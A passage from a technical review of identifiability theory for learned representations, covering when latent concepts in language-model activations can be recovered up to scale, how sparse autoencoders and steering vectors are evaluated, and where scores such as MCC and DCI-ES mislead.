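The matrix A also loses information. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million possible assignments, and an activation with 4,096 coordinates can't store a million log-probabilities separately. Even if the formula held exactly, we couldn't in general recover log p(c | x) from f(x). The guarantee is therefore weaker than linear identification as used so far, where the matrix is invertible.

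#### Evidence for a concept and the amount of it

In this result, the logarithm of a probability appears linearly. It measures how strongly the context supports a concept, which can differ greatly from how much of the concept is present. A three-word French sentence and a page of French are equally French, but the page gives much stronger evidence that the language is French. If the log-odds of French are 3 for the sentence and 30 for the page, a linear probe for those log-odds scores the page ten times as high.

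The difference is larger for concepts that come in degrees. Suppose formality has levels 0, 1 and 2. For one text the three levels have probabilities of 1%, 98% and 1%, and for another 49%, 2% and 49%. The expected formality is 1 for both texts, but the log-probability of the middle level is −0.02 for the first and −3.9 for the second. So the theorem gives no reason to think the expected level is a linear function of the activation.

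Steering works on the same scale. Liu and colleagues point out that adding a steering vector to the final activation amounts to changing the log-probabilities of a concept. For a yes-or-no concept, each unit of steering strength adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. This fits the formula that Bigelow and colleagues used for personas and gives some support to their choice of log-odds as the scale for belief, but it doesn't establish log-odds as the scale for a trait such as narcissism.

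Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on 27 sets of word pairs. Within each set, the two words in a pair differ in the same yes-or-no concept. For each concept, they computed a direction from the differences between the paired words' activations and separately trained a linear classifier. The theorem predicts that each classifier should align with its own concept's direction and not with the others. In Llama 2 and Pythia models, the dot products between classifiers and their own concepts' directions were close to 1, and those with other concepts' directions were lower. They also report consistent results for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1.

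Many other theories would predict the same table. The classifiers learned from the same pairs that supplied the directions, so a match on the diagonal isn't surprising. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions also tend to be nearly orthogonal. Yes-or-no concepts can't show whether a scale is curved. Texts that vary separately in how formal they are and in how much evidence they give of formality would be more informative, because log-probability and degree of formality would then lead to different predictions.

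Liu and colleagues also use the theorem to score sparse autoencoders. They look for the feature z whose exponential, e^z, correlates best with a classifier's probability for a concept. The average correlation was below 0.8 for all four kinds of autoencoder they trained. But identifying representations up to a linear map does not fix the scale of z. Doubling a feature and halving its direction vector leaves the autoencoder's output unchanged, but it can change the score because e^(2z) is not a linear function of e^z.

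## Assumptions that fix each latent up to scale

Linear identification allows latent variables to mix, while elementwise identification allows a nonlinear distortion of each one. To say what a coordinate represents and also trust its magnitude, a researcher needs one assumption that rules out mixing and another that rules out nonlinear distortion. The remaining map is both elementwise and affine, so it can only reorder, rescale and shift the latent variables, as the comparison of classes showed. Researchers have made these assumptions about the distribution of the latent variables, the decoder, how examples differ from each other, and how the data are collected.

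### Assuming a distribution

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, keep the auxiliary variable u from nonlinear ICA. They also assume that, for each u, every latent variable follows a distribution from an *exponential family*. In the simplest case, its density is proportional to

Q_i(z_i) exp(T_i(z_i) λ_i(u)).

Statisticians call T_i the *sufficient statistic*. Only λ_i depends on u. For example, if z_i is Gaussian with mean 0 and a variance that changes with u, then T_i(z_i) = z_i² and λ_i(u) = −1/(2σ_i²(u)).

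Suppose a second model, with latent variables z̃ and statistics T̃_i, gives the same distribution of data for every u. Take any observation and divide its density under u by its density under a reference value u₀. The factors Q_i cancel, and so does the decoder's stretching of space, because neither depends on u. The logarithm of what remains gives

Σ_i T_i(z_i)(λ_i(u) − λ_i(u₀)) = Σ_i T̃_i(z̃_i)(λ̃_i(u) − λ̃_i(u₀)) + k(u),

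where k(u) doesn't depend on the observation. This has the same form as the equation for the softmax, with values of u in place of tokens. Given n + 1 sufficiently different values of u, we can solve it and obtain

T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + b, with A an invertible matrix.

The theorem therefore fixes the sufficient statistics up to an affine map. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) shows that this follows from the exponential-family form alone, without assuming that the latent variables are independent or that the decoder is smooth. The consequence for z depends on T, as three Gaussian cases show. In each, we assume both models use the same kind of Gaussian.

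If only the means change with u, then T_i(z_i) = z_i and the latent variables are identified up to an affine map, z = Az̃ + b, which can still mix them. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that no further argument can remove this mixing, because we can rotate the latent variables and adjust the means to compensate.

If only the variances change, T_i(z_i) = z_i². Because this statistic first falls and then rises, a further theorem reduces A to a permutation and scaling, so z_i² = a z̃_j² + b for some j. Both squares range over all the numbers from 0 upwards, so b = 0 and a > 0. Hence z_i = √a z̃_j or z_i = −√a z̃_j, and only the order, scale and sign remain unknown.

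If means and variances both change, each variable has two statistics, z_i and z_i², and the theorem requires 2n + 1 values of u. The theorem then implies that both statistics are polynomials of degree at most two in a single z̃_j. If z_i contained a z̃_j² term, z_i² would contain a fourth power, so z_i must be affine in z̃_j. Only the order, scale and shift of the variables remain unknown.

These conclusions all depend on choosing the Gaussian family in advance. In Khemakhem and colleagues' general theorem, the learner also chooses T, so the elementwise maps can again be nonlinear. Suppose z is Gaussian with a variance that changes with u. The code c = z + z³ also follows an exponential family for each u, whose statistic is z² written as a function of c. A learner that may choose any statistic can therefore fit the data equally well with z or c.

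Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed the result for discrete observations too, but they later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

#### Mixtures without an observed label

In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) do without the observed u. They assume that the latent vector follows a mixture of Gaussians, with an unknown number of components, and that the decoder is *piecewise affine* (affine on each of several regions), as neural networks with ReLU activations are. If the decoder is also continuous and injective (different latent vectors never give the same output), the data identify the latent variables up to an affine map.

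Neither assumption is enough alone. Let c = z when z is below zero and c = 2z when it is above. The decoder for c is still piecewise affine, so this code satisfies the assumption about decoders. But it violates the assumption about the distribution, because the density of c drops by half at zero, while a Gaussian mixture has a smooth density. A smoothly bent code, such as c = z + z³, violates the assumption about decoders because its decoder has curved pieces.

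To rule out mixing as well, Kivva and colleagues assume that the latent variables are independent within each component, and that for some pair of components, the ratio of a variable's variances in the two components is different for every variable. Suppose two variables both have variance 1 in the first component, and variances 4 and 9 in the second. Apart from rescaling, only rotations and reflections keep the variables independent in the first component. The second component has elliptical contours, and a rotation keeps their axes aligned with the coordinate axes only if its angle is a multiple of 90°. If both variances in the second component were 4, any rotation would keep the variables independent in both components.

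The guarantee may be fragile in practice. A mixture of enough Gaussians can approximate any distribution, and a large enough ReLU network can approximate any continuous curve on a bounded range. Kivva and colleagues see this as an advantage because the assumptions don't reduce the model's expressive power. But a model can also approximate a nonlinearly transformed latent variable and the decoder that compensates for it as closely as we like, and so fit the data almost perfectly, because the theorem excludes only an exact fit. Kivva and colleagues leave the effects of finite data for future work and acknowledge that piecewise affine decoders may not describe real problems.

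They also trained an autoencoder of this type ten times on images of handwritten digits. The average correlation between matched coordinates from different runs was about 0.7, or 0.91 to 0.94 when the runs' codes were first aligned linearly. We would expect this if training removed most of the curvature but left some mixing, although agreement between runs doesn't show that any run found the true latent variables.

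#### Many tasks

*Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (Chen, Horwood and colleagues, 2023) trains one network to predict many measured quantities. The network computes a shared vector h(x) with d coordinates and predicts each quantity as a weighted sum of them. The tasks correspond to the tokens in a language model. If two networks make the same predictions on d tasks, and the tasks' weight vectors are linearly independent in both networks, an invertible matrix relates their shared vectors. If the true quantities are weighted sums of d latent variables, h also recovers those variables up to a linear map.

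To remove the mixing, Chen and colleagues assume that in each task some latent variables cause the measured quantity and others result from it, and that this division changes between tasks. They model each latent variable as Gaussian given the task and the measured quantity. Its variance depends only on the task, but its mean can depend on both. Given at least 2d + 1 sufficiently different combinations of task and measured quantity, these assumptions fix the latent variables up to permutation and scaling.

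The latent variables here get their scale from the quantities the network predicts. If a material's thermal conductivity is a weighted sum of several latent variables, its logarithm generally isn't a weighted sum of those same variables. So a researcher who records the logarithm and assumes that it is a weighted sum of latent variables is assuming different latent variables.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 80 properties of 21,263 superconductors. The average correlation between matched coordinates from different training runs was 0.99 with 5 latent variables, 0.97 with 10 and 0.85 with 20, but only 0.46 with 40. They infer that the 80 properties contain at most 10 to 20 independent tasks. So a large set of tasks can constrain the code much less than the same number of independent tasks would.

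### Assuming a linear decoder

A linear decoder removes curvature in one step. Suppose h = Az, and a learner finds a code φ(z) that also has a linear decoder, so h = Âφ(z). If both matrices are injective, Â has a left inverse Â⁺, with Â⁺Â equal to the identity matrix. Multiplying Az = Âφ(z) by Â⁺ gives

φ(z) = Â⁺Az,

so φ is linear. If another theorem has already shown that φ is elementwise, each row of Â⁺A can have only one non-zero entry, and c_j = a_j z_π(j). If the decoders may also add constants, a shift remains.

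For example, let h = (z, 2z). The code c = z³ contains all the information in h, but its decoder, (∛c, 2∛c), is nonlinear, so a learner restricted to linear decoders can't return this code.

Researchers often assume that a language model has more concepts than its activations have dimensions, in which case A can't be injective. The argument about curvature still works if we already know that φ is elementwise, each latent variable can vary by itself, and no column of A is zero. Changing z_k then moves h along a fixed direction, in proportion to the change in z_k. In the learner's model, the same movement is along a fixed direction and proportional to the change in φ_j(z_k). Both descriptions can hold only if φ_j is affine. Showing that φ is elementwise is harder, because most theorems that do so require an injective decoder.

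#### A temporal model of activations

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, apply this step to language models. They describe the activation h_t at the t-th token by

h_t = Az_t,

z_t = Σ_τ B_τ z_(t−τ) + Mz_t + ε_t.

The matrix B_τ gives the influence of concepts from τ tokens earlier, M gives the influence of concepts on each other at the same token, and ε_t is independent noise.

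Song and colleagues start from an existing theorem that gives elementwise identification for nonlinear models of this type. The earlier latent variables serve as u because they change the distribution of the current ones. The theorem requires a smooth density that varies enough with the past, and dependencies sparse enough that no variable has a neighbour linked to all of that variable's other neighbours. If the decoder is also assumed to be linear, the only remaining ambiguity is permutation and scaling.

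On artificial data with 128 to 1,024 latent variables, the learned code had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true variables, while a nonlinear method ran out of memory above 200. These results support the fitting method more than the theorem, which relies on higher derivatives of the noise's log-density. The noise was Laplace, so its log-density is two straight lines that meet at a point, and those derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The method may have succeeded for the same reason as linear ICA, which can separate independent non-Gaussian noise without using these derivatives.

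Song and colleagues then trained the model on activations from Pythia-160M. In the trained model, for example, a feature for "appeals" in legal text tends to precede a feature for "affirmed". The model performed about as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders on standard benchmarks. These results are about which features the model learns and how they relate, not whether doubling a feature's value doubles the amount of a concept.

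### Assuming sparse changes

If the decoder is linear, sparsity can remove the mixing. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* does this with pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. "Pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three of five. If an activation is h = Az, where z is the vector of concepts, the difference between a pair's activations is Aδ, where δ is the change in z. Concepts that never change within a pair drop out of this difference, so A needs to be injective only on the ones that do change.

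The method trains a linear encoder R and a linear decoder Q to reconstruct these differences. Perfect reconstruction means QRAδ = Aδ for every δ in the data. If the changes span the space of varying concepts, then QRA = A. If the code also has as many coordinates as there are varying concepts, RA is square, and it is invertible because A is injective. If L is its inverse, then Q = AL and the learned code for a change δ is L⁻¹δ. Reconstruction alone allows any invertible L, so every code coordinate may still mix all the concepts.

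The second stage requires the learned code to have no more non-zero entries, on average, than the true changes. Suppose there are two concepts, and half the pairs have δ = (1, 0) and half have δ = (0, 1), so the average number of non-zero entries is 1. Rotating the code by 45° turns these changes into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which raises the average to 2. Each column of L⁻¹ is the code for one of the two changes, so the average stays at 1 only if each column has a single non-zero entry, which makes L a permutation and scaling.

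The general theorem needs two conditions. First, for each concept, every other concept must change in at least one of the pairs where that concept stays fixed. This condition fails if two concepts always change together. Second, the sizes of the changes must vary continuously, or at least avoid exact coincidences. The unit changes above meet only the weaker form of the second condition, which is enough for the proof.

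Coincidences can make the wrong code sparser than the right one. Suppose δ is (1, 1) in 40% of pairs, (1, −1) in another 40%, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) in 10% each. The true changes have 1.8 non-zeros on average. After a 45° rotation, the first two kinds of change lie along the axes and the average falls to 1.2, so the learner would accept the rotated code. Changes of exactly equal size could realistically occur in text, because many concepts, such as whether a sentence is in French, have only two values.

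The table gives the paper's average correlations between single code coordinates and concept labels on the final-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a word | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender of a word | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Two concepts change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
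| Correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The largest gain over ordinary sparse autoencoders was on correlated concepts, where the theory predicts one. On refusal, the gain was well within the reported variation. The linear probes, which learn from the labels, did better on all four real-world datasets. Steering vectors from codes with higher identification scores also tended to point more accurately towards the target activations. But when the autoencoder had more coordinates than there were varying concepts, steering accuracy rose while the identification score fell substantially.

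None of these experiments tests the scale. The steering test used cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, and binary labels can't show whether the relationship between the code and a concept is curved. The experiments therefore test only whether the method separates concepts. The claim that equal steps in the code are equal steps in a concept still depends on assuming h = Az.

### Selecting data by concept

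A scale can also come from the way somebody selects the data. Suppose a researcher builds two datasets from a large collection of ball photographs. A photograph at height z enters the first with a probability proportional to exp(−(z − 0.7)²/0.08), and the second with a probability proportional to exp(−(z − 0.3)²/0.08). The logarithm of the ratio between the two is

((z − 0.3)² − (z − 0.7)²)/0.08 = 10z − 5.

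A classifier trained to tell the datasets apart can learn this number, up to a constant, from the images alone. Each extra 0.1 of height adds 1 to the classifier's log-odds, wherever the ball starts and however complicated the decoder is.

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version. The paper defines a concept as a weighted sum of latent variables, and assumes that each dataset selects for particular values of one or more concepts, with Gaussian noise. The decoder can be any differentiable injective function. For every two concepts, some dataset must select for the first but not the second, so that the two can be distinguished. Under further conditions on the variety of the datasets, the data fix the concepts' values up to order, scale and shift.

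Recovering n concepts typically takes n + 2 datasets, including the unselected one, regardless of the number of other latent variables. For five concepts in a space of 1,000 latent variables, that would be about seven datasets, whereas methods that recover the whole space generally need about 1,000. On artificial data with nonlinear decoders and two to four concepts, the learned values explained 94–97% of the variance.

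If the researcher's choices followed a Gaussian in z³, the classifier's log-odds would be linear in z³. So under the theorem, the scale depends on how the researcher selects the data rather than on the network. That may be an improvement, since a researcher can control the selection when the concept has a measured scale. Formality and honesty have no such scale, so we would have to assume that people's judgements of them have Gaussian errors on the scale we care about.

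Rajendran and colleagues' experiment on a language model assumes that the model already encodes truth linearly, and doesn't use this result to establish a scale. They steer the model with a vector that varies with the question, which raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA from 25.7% to 29.5%. A standard difference-of-averages vector raised it to 28.8%.

#### Interventions

Interventions on latent variables can separate them when another assumption limits the curvature of the map from the learned code to the latents. Ahuja and colleagues' *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2023) assumes that the decoder is a polynomial. Suppose it has degree p and a linear function of the data can recover every product of up to p latent variables, including powers. If the learned decoder is also a polynomial of degree p, then each latent z_i, and each of its powers up to z_i^p, is a polynomial of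 degree at most p in the code. If z_i had degree 2 or more in the code, z_i^p would have degree at least 2p, which exceeds p. So z_i has degree 1, and the code matches the latents up to an affine map.

Suppose an intervention holds z_i at one value while the other latents vary freely. The only weighted sums of the latents that stay constant are then multiples of z_i. So if a learner must keep one code coordinate constant on the intervened data, that coordinate recovers z_i up to scale and shift.

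Buchholz and colleagues (2023) allow a general nonlinear decoder, but assume that the latent variables are Gaussian and influence one another linearly. Interventions on each variable then identify them up to order and scale. In language models, a researcher can change the text but can't directly set a latent variable, so to use either result, they need a reason to think that an edit to the text changes only one latent variable.

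### Where the scale comes from

Each method gets its scale from an assumption that a nonlinear change of variable would break.

| Method | What removes curvature | What removes mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian latent variables with an observed u | each variable is Gaussian for every u | variances change with u |
| Gaussian mixture | the mixture together with a piecewise affine decoder | variance ratios differ between variables |
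| Many tasks | measured quantities are weighted sums of latent variables | Gaussian distributions change between tasks |
| Temporal model | linear decoder | sparse dependencies that vary with the past |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | linear decoder | sparse changes between texts |
| Selection by concept | Gaussian selection | datasets select for different concepts |
| Interventions with a polynomial decoder | polynomial of known degree | each intervention holds one variable fixed |

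If a method's assumptions hold, a linear function of its code can give the exact value of a latent variable or of a weighted sum of several. Adding 0.1 to a code coordinate then changes the corresponding latent variable by a fixed amount, whatever its starting value. Adding a fixed vector to an activation has the same kind of constant effect only if the activation is a linear function of the latent variables.

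#### The circularity objection

The temporal model and the sparse shift autoencoder both assume that a network encodes concepts linearly, so neither is evidence for this to someone sceptical of probes and steering. If h = Az, then adding α times the k-th column of A to h raises z_k by exactly α, and showing this requires no identification theorem. The theorems provide a way to find that column without labels, which addresses the separate concern that a learned direction might mix several concepts.

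Song and colleagues defend linearity by arguing that other successful interpretability methods assume it, that linear models are easier to understand, and that nonlinear methods can't yet handle thousands of latent variables. These are good reasons to try a linear model, but they aren't evidence that it is true. They also cite findings that linear approximations capture much of the variance in activations in some contexts. This is weak evidence about scale, since a straight line also explains 84% of the variance in the cube example.

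The assumption partly involves choosing a variable, as with the layer that stores the cube of a height. If h = Aφ(z) with a nonlinear elementwise φ, both methods would recover φ(z) up to scale. So we assume both that some elementwise transformation of the latents makes the encoding linear and that the transformed variables are the ones we mean when we talk about the concepts. The first claim is false for the layer that stores a length and an angle, because transforming the two variables separately cannot make that layer linear.

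Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, offer some independent evidence for the first claim. They added a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was similar to the activation for a picture of both. Across ten further examples, the sum resembled the combined picture's activation significantly more than the two separate activations resembled each other. Adding the pixels instead did not have this effect.

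This supports additivity between concepts, but each object was either present or absent, and every coordinate map is affine on two values. Klindt and colleagues are right that if additivity holds for all latent values and the encoding is continuous, the encoding is linear. But additivity for all values also covers adding two amounts of the same concept, such as a little pink and a little more pink, which the experiment didn't include.

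They also argue from theory that a network trained to classify must encode latent variables linearly if the task depends on all of those variables and the map from them to activations is invertible. This argument would avoid circularity, because linearity would be derived instead of assumed. For a language model, somebody would still have to show that the training task meets the theorem's conditions. The softmax theorem doesn't remove that need, since it relates two models' activations to each other and not to the variables behind the text.

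Better evidence would come from concepts that have a measured scale and more than two levels. If the encoding is linear on that scale, equal steps should change the activation by the same vector from any starting point, whatever values the other concepts take. The results so far are not encouraging. Distances between number activations in Llama 3-8B fit a logarithmic scale much better than a linear one, and release dates in Llama 2-7B lie along a curve. A linear encoding for dates or numbers wouldn't prove that formality is encoded linearly either, but it would make that assumption more plausible.

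Agreement between methods with different assumptions would also support those assumptions. Suppose one researcher selects texts by formality with carefully controlled noise, and another trains a sparse shift autoencoder on pairs of texts. If the two codes for formality form a straight line when plotted against each other, then either both assumptions about scale are right or both are wrong in the same way. The more the assumptions differ, the less likely it seems that they are wrong in the same way.

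#### Amounts of different concepts

Even if all the assumptions hold, the unit and sign of each latent variable remain unknown. One label can settle the sign, but not the unit. Suppose a text's formality code is 4 and its politeness code is 2. If we divide the formality code by 10 and multiply its decoder vector by 10, nothing else changes, but the formality code is now 0.4, below the politeness code. So we can't conclude from the codes that the text is more formal than polite, or that a steering vector changed formality more than politeness.

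More claims are meaningful within one concept than across concepts. The ratio between two changes in formality doesn't depend on the unit or on a shift. "Twice as formal" also requires a known zero, which a method doesn't provide if it leaves the shift undetermined. Sparse shift autoencoders work with changes, where zero means no change, so they can support "twice the change in formality" but not "twice as formal".

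The missing unit also affects the links between concepts in the temporal model. Song and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.99 from a feature for official vocabulary to one for formal verbs, and 0.81 from nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them. If we double the receiving feature's values and halve its decoder vector, the activations stay the same but the coefficient doubles. Changing the units can therefore change which of two non-zero coefficients is larger, but not whether a coefficient is zero.

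A researcher can create a common unit by dividing each code by its standard deviation. One unit is then a typical variation in a particular collection of texts, so it changes with the collection. Matching two concepts by their effect on a single outcome, as in the test with two steering vectors, gives a common unit for that outcome only. Either unit may be useful if the researcher states which one the comparison uses.

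## Testing which identification a representation has, and wording the claim to match

Suppose a researcher finds a code coordinate that seems to track how formal a text is, and wants to report that it measures formality. The researcher should first state the claim in terms of the latent variable and work out which class of maps leaves it true, then test whether the map from the latent variables to the code belongs to that class, and report only what the test supports. "Measures formality" might mean that texts with higher values are more formal, which requires elementwise identification and one label to determine the direction. It might also mean that equal steps in the code are equal steps in formality, which requires identification up to permutation, scaling and shift.

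### Choosing the class

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues offer a short guide to choosing the class in their position paper on causality.

| Task | Weakest class they list | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classification | Affine | preserves linear separability |
| Steering | Blockwise | a concept may occupy a subspace |
| Knowledge editing | Elementwise | an edit needs individual elements |

Their claim that the elementwise class is the strongest fails if the class allows any invertible function of each variable. They never define the class formally, but in a case study on sparse autoencoders they ask for a code that equals the concepts times a permutation matrix and a diagonal matrix. Elsewhere they describe recovery up to permutation and rescaling as recovery up to elementwise transformations. So they probably mean permutation and scaling. If so, their ranking is right, because every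 such map is also affine and blockwise. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by separating "elementwise linear" from "elementwise nonlinear" recovery and calling only the linear kind the strongest.

The guide also sorts by task, but two claims about the same task can need different classes. A classifier that thresholds one latent variable works under any elementwise map, while a classifier on a weighted sum of latent variables needs the affine class.

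For steering, blockwise identification supports copying a whole block from another input, but not the claim that adding a fixed vector always pushes a concept the same way. Suppose a block of two code coordinates gives a ball's position as a distance and an angle from the middle of the picture's lower edge. Copying both coordinates from another photograph puts the ball where it is in that photograph, and this would work for any invertible description of the position. But the effect of adding 10° to the angle depends on where the ball starts. At distance 1, it raises a ball at 45° from a height of 0.71 to 0.82, but lowers a ball at 135° from 0.71 to 0.57.

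### Correlations and fits

If the researcher knows the true latent values for a sample of cases, four scores can separate the main classes. Two are versions of the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), which pairs each latent variable with a different code coordinate to maximize the average absolute correlation. The Pearson version measures closeness to a straight line, and the Spearman version uses only ranks. The third score is from a linear fit, which predicts each latent variable from all the code coordinates together. The fourth is from a monotone fit, which predicts each latent variable from one coordinate, using the best function that only rises or only falls.

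The table gives the exact scores for two independent latent variables, both uniform on [0, 1].

| Code | Pearson MCC | Spearman MCC | Linear fit, R² | Monotone fit, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5z₁, −2z₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z₁³, z₂³ | 0.92 | 1 | 0.84 | 1 |
| z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂ | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.50 |
| (z₁ + z₂)³, (z₁ − z₂)³ | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Curvature lowers the Pearson score but not the Spearman score. Mixing lowers both but leaves the linear fit perfect. The last code is both mixed and curved, and none of its scores is 1.

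A Pearson correlation of 0.92 could come from noise instead of curvature, and the Spearman correlation helps distinguish the two. If the latent variable and the noise are both normal, noise that lowers the Pearson correlation to 0.92 lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.91, whereas curvature alone would leave it at 1.

All of these scores compare the code with the researcher's numbers. If those numbers are formality ratings, which may establish only an order, the Spearman score and the monotone fit are the ones to report.

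#### Where the scores mislead

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues tested such scores on representations they specified directly instead of training, so any wrong result was due to the score. Every score they examined failed in some common situation.

Correlation between the latent variables can raise the MCC of a code that mixes them. If z₁ and z₂ have the same variance, the code (2z₁ + z₂, z₁ + 2z₂) has a Pearson MCC of 0.89 when they are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, although it mixes them equally in both cases. A researcher who can choose the examples can do a better check by varying z₁ while holding z₂ fixed. If both coordinates of the code change, it mixes the latent variables.

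The MCC can also stay high when a code loses latent variables. When Joshi, Saulus and colleagues dropped nine of ten independent variables from a code, the MCC was still 1, because it was computed only on the one pair that could be matched. The R² of a linear fit fell roughly in proportion to the number of variables dropped.

Large codes can make the MCC too low or too high. If a code stores each variable as several numbers, such as a sine and a cosine, no single coordinate matches that variable well. The Pearson MCC fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per variable to about 0.65 with ten, although the variables were fully recoverable. A large code also offers many chances for an accidental match. In one test with half as many coordinates as samples, pure noise scored 0.83.

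One paper concludes that the MCC is unreliable once the number of coordinates m exceeds a tenth of the number of samples n. But its own analysis puts the largest correlation expected by chance at roughly √(2 log m / n), which doesn't depend on m/n alone. With m/n equal to one half, the formula gives 0.57 for 5 coordinates and 10 samples, but 0.05 for 4,096 coordinates and 8,192 samples. The paper also recommends reporting the MCC of a random code of the same size on the same number of samples, which seems safer.

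### Agreement between training runs

A researcher who doesn't know the latent values can still train the same method twice and compare the two codes. Suppose one run learns z³ and the other learns ∛z. The Spearman correlation between the two coordinates is 1, but the Pearson correlation is 0.79. The method has fixed the order but not the scale, so any claim about equal steps would depend on which run the researcher used.

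Comparing runs can thus expose a missing guarantee if they disagree, but even if they agree, it can't establish that the code has the right scale, because statistical identifiability doesn't imply structural identifiability.

Sparse autoencoders can differ in more than the scale of their features. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, cite experiments by Leask and colleagues that compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same model. About a third of the larger autoencoder's features were missing from the smaller one. No elementwise map can link two such codes, so a claim about one of the missing features needs to name the autoencoder it came from.

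### The DCI-ES scores and the loss-capacity curve

Eastwood and colleagues use separate scores, so a poor result also indicates what went wrong. They train a probe to predict the latent variables from the code and record how much each code coordinate contributes to each prediction.

- *Disentanglement* (D) is 1 if each coordinate helps to predict only one latent variable, and 0 if each helps equally with all of them.
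- *Completeness* (C) is 1 if each latent variable needs only one coordinate, and 0 if all coordinates contribute equally.
- *Informativeness* (I) is 1 minus the error of a probe flexible enough to extract everything the code contains.
- *Explicitness* (E) measures how simple a probe can be and still do that well.

S stands for size, the number of latent variables divided by the number of coordinates. D and C are strict because they use entropy. With two latent variables, a coordinate with 90% of its importance on one and 10% on the other has a D of only 0.53.

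Explicitness (E) is computed from the *loss-capacity curve*, which plots a probe's error against its flexibility. For the code c = z³ again, with polynomials in c as the probes, a straight line leaves 16% of the variance of z unexplained, a quadratic 6%, a cubic 3% and a quartic 2%. E is 1 minus the ratio of two areas. The first, 0.125, is the area between the curve and a horizontal line through its lowest point. The second, 1.5, is the area of a triangle whose height is the gap between the error of always guessing the mean (100%) and the best possible error (0%), and whose width is the range of degrees, from 1 to 4. E is therefore 0.92.

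A code can have a high E without being close to linear, because the formula compares each probe with the best probe for the same code. For c = z¹⁰, E is 0.80, although a straight line explains only 44% of the variance and even the quartic explains only 70%. Anyone claiming that a code is linear should report the linear probe's error, the first point on the curve, alongside E.

In these terms, the results of Eastwood and colleagues about perfect scores are as follows.

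| Scores equal to 1 | What they establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D, C and I | elementwise identification | z₁³, z₂³ |
| I and E | linear identification | z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂ |
| D, C, I and E | the correct variables up to order and sign, once standardised | 5z₁, −2z₂ |

The results for D and C assume that the code has as many coordinates as there are latent variables, and that a coordinate has zero importance exactly when the probe ignores it. The results that use E also assume that the simplest probe is linear. These results give no exact conclusion for scores of 0.95. A sparse autoencoder with thousands of features and a handful of labelled concepts also violates the assumption of equal numbers of coordinates and latent variables.

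### Good scores and poor steering

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied these scores to language models and checked whether the scores predicted the effects of steering. They wrote a grammar that generates sentences with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). It produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. They could also make two concept values co-occur more often in training, for example by making more of the science sentences positive.

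They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations. These included ReLU, top-k and sparse shift autoencoders, and SpADE, which allows more varied arrangements of concepts. For comparison, they trained linear probes on the labels and used public autoencoders trained on ordinary text.

The probes had the highest MCC until the correlation between the two concept values passed 0.9. Sparse shift and top-k autoencoders generally did best among the methods that don't use labels, but their MCCs were still well below 1, probably because each concept was spread over many features. Every kind of autoencoder had high DCI-ES scores for disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low scores for completeness. Most features responded to one concept, but a probe typically needed about ten features per concept before its performance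 levelled off.

Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a concept's best feature might have a weak effect, but would not affect other concepts. They set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data, then used a probe on the model's final layer to measure the change in log-odds for every concept value.

They summarised the results with two ratios. *Selectivity* is the change in the target divided by the summed changes in all values of the other concepts, ignoring signs. *Independence* is the same change divided by the summed changes in the target when they steered the other concepts' features. The table shows average scores when the correlation in the training data was 0.1, with the best single score in brackets.

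| Autoencoder | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| Top-k | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Sparse shift | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |

A feature for one of the four domains is compared with seven unrelated concept values, so its selectivity would be 0.14 if it moved all eight equally. A selectivity of 0.29 means that the feature moved its target about twice as much as it moved the average unrelated value, and 0.84 means about six times as much. Steering therefore favoured its target, but in every average the side effects together were larger than the intended effect. Raising the correlation in the training data to 0.9 lowered some averages and raised others, and all stayed below 0.8.

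Identification scores didn't predict which method would steer best, either. In Pythia, the sparse shift autoencoder was among the best at matching concepts, but its selectivity was about a third of the top-k autoencoder's. Some of that difference may come from the choice of layer, because Mueller and colleagues trained the sparse shift autoencoders on the final layer and the others on a middle layer.

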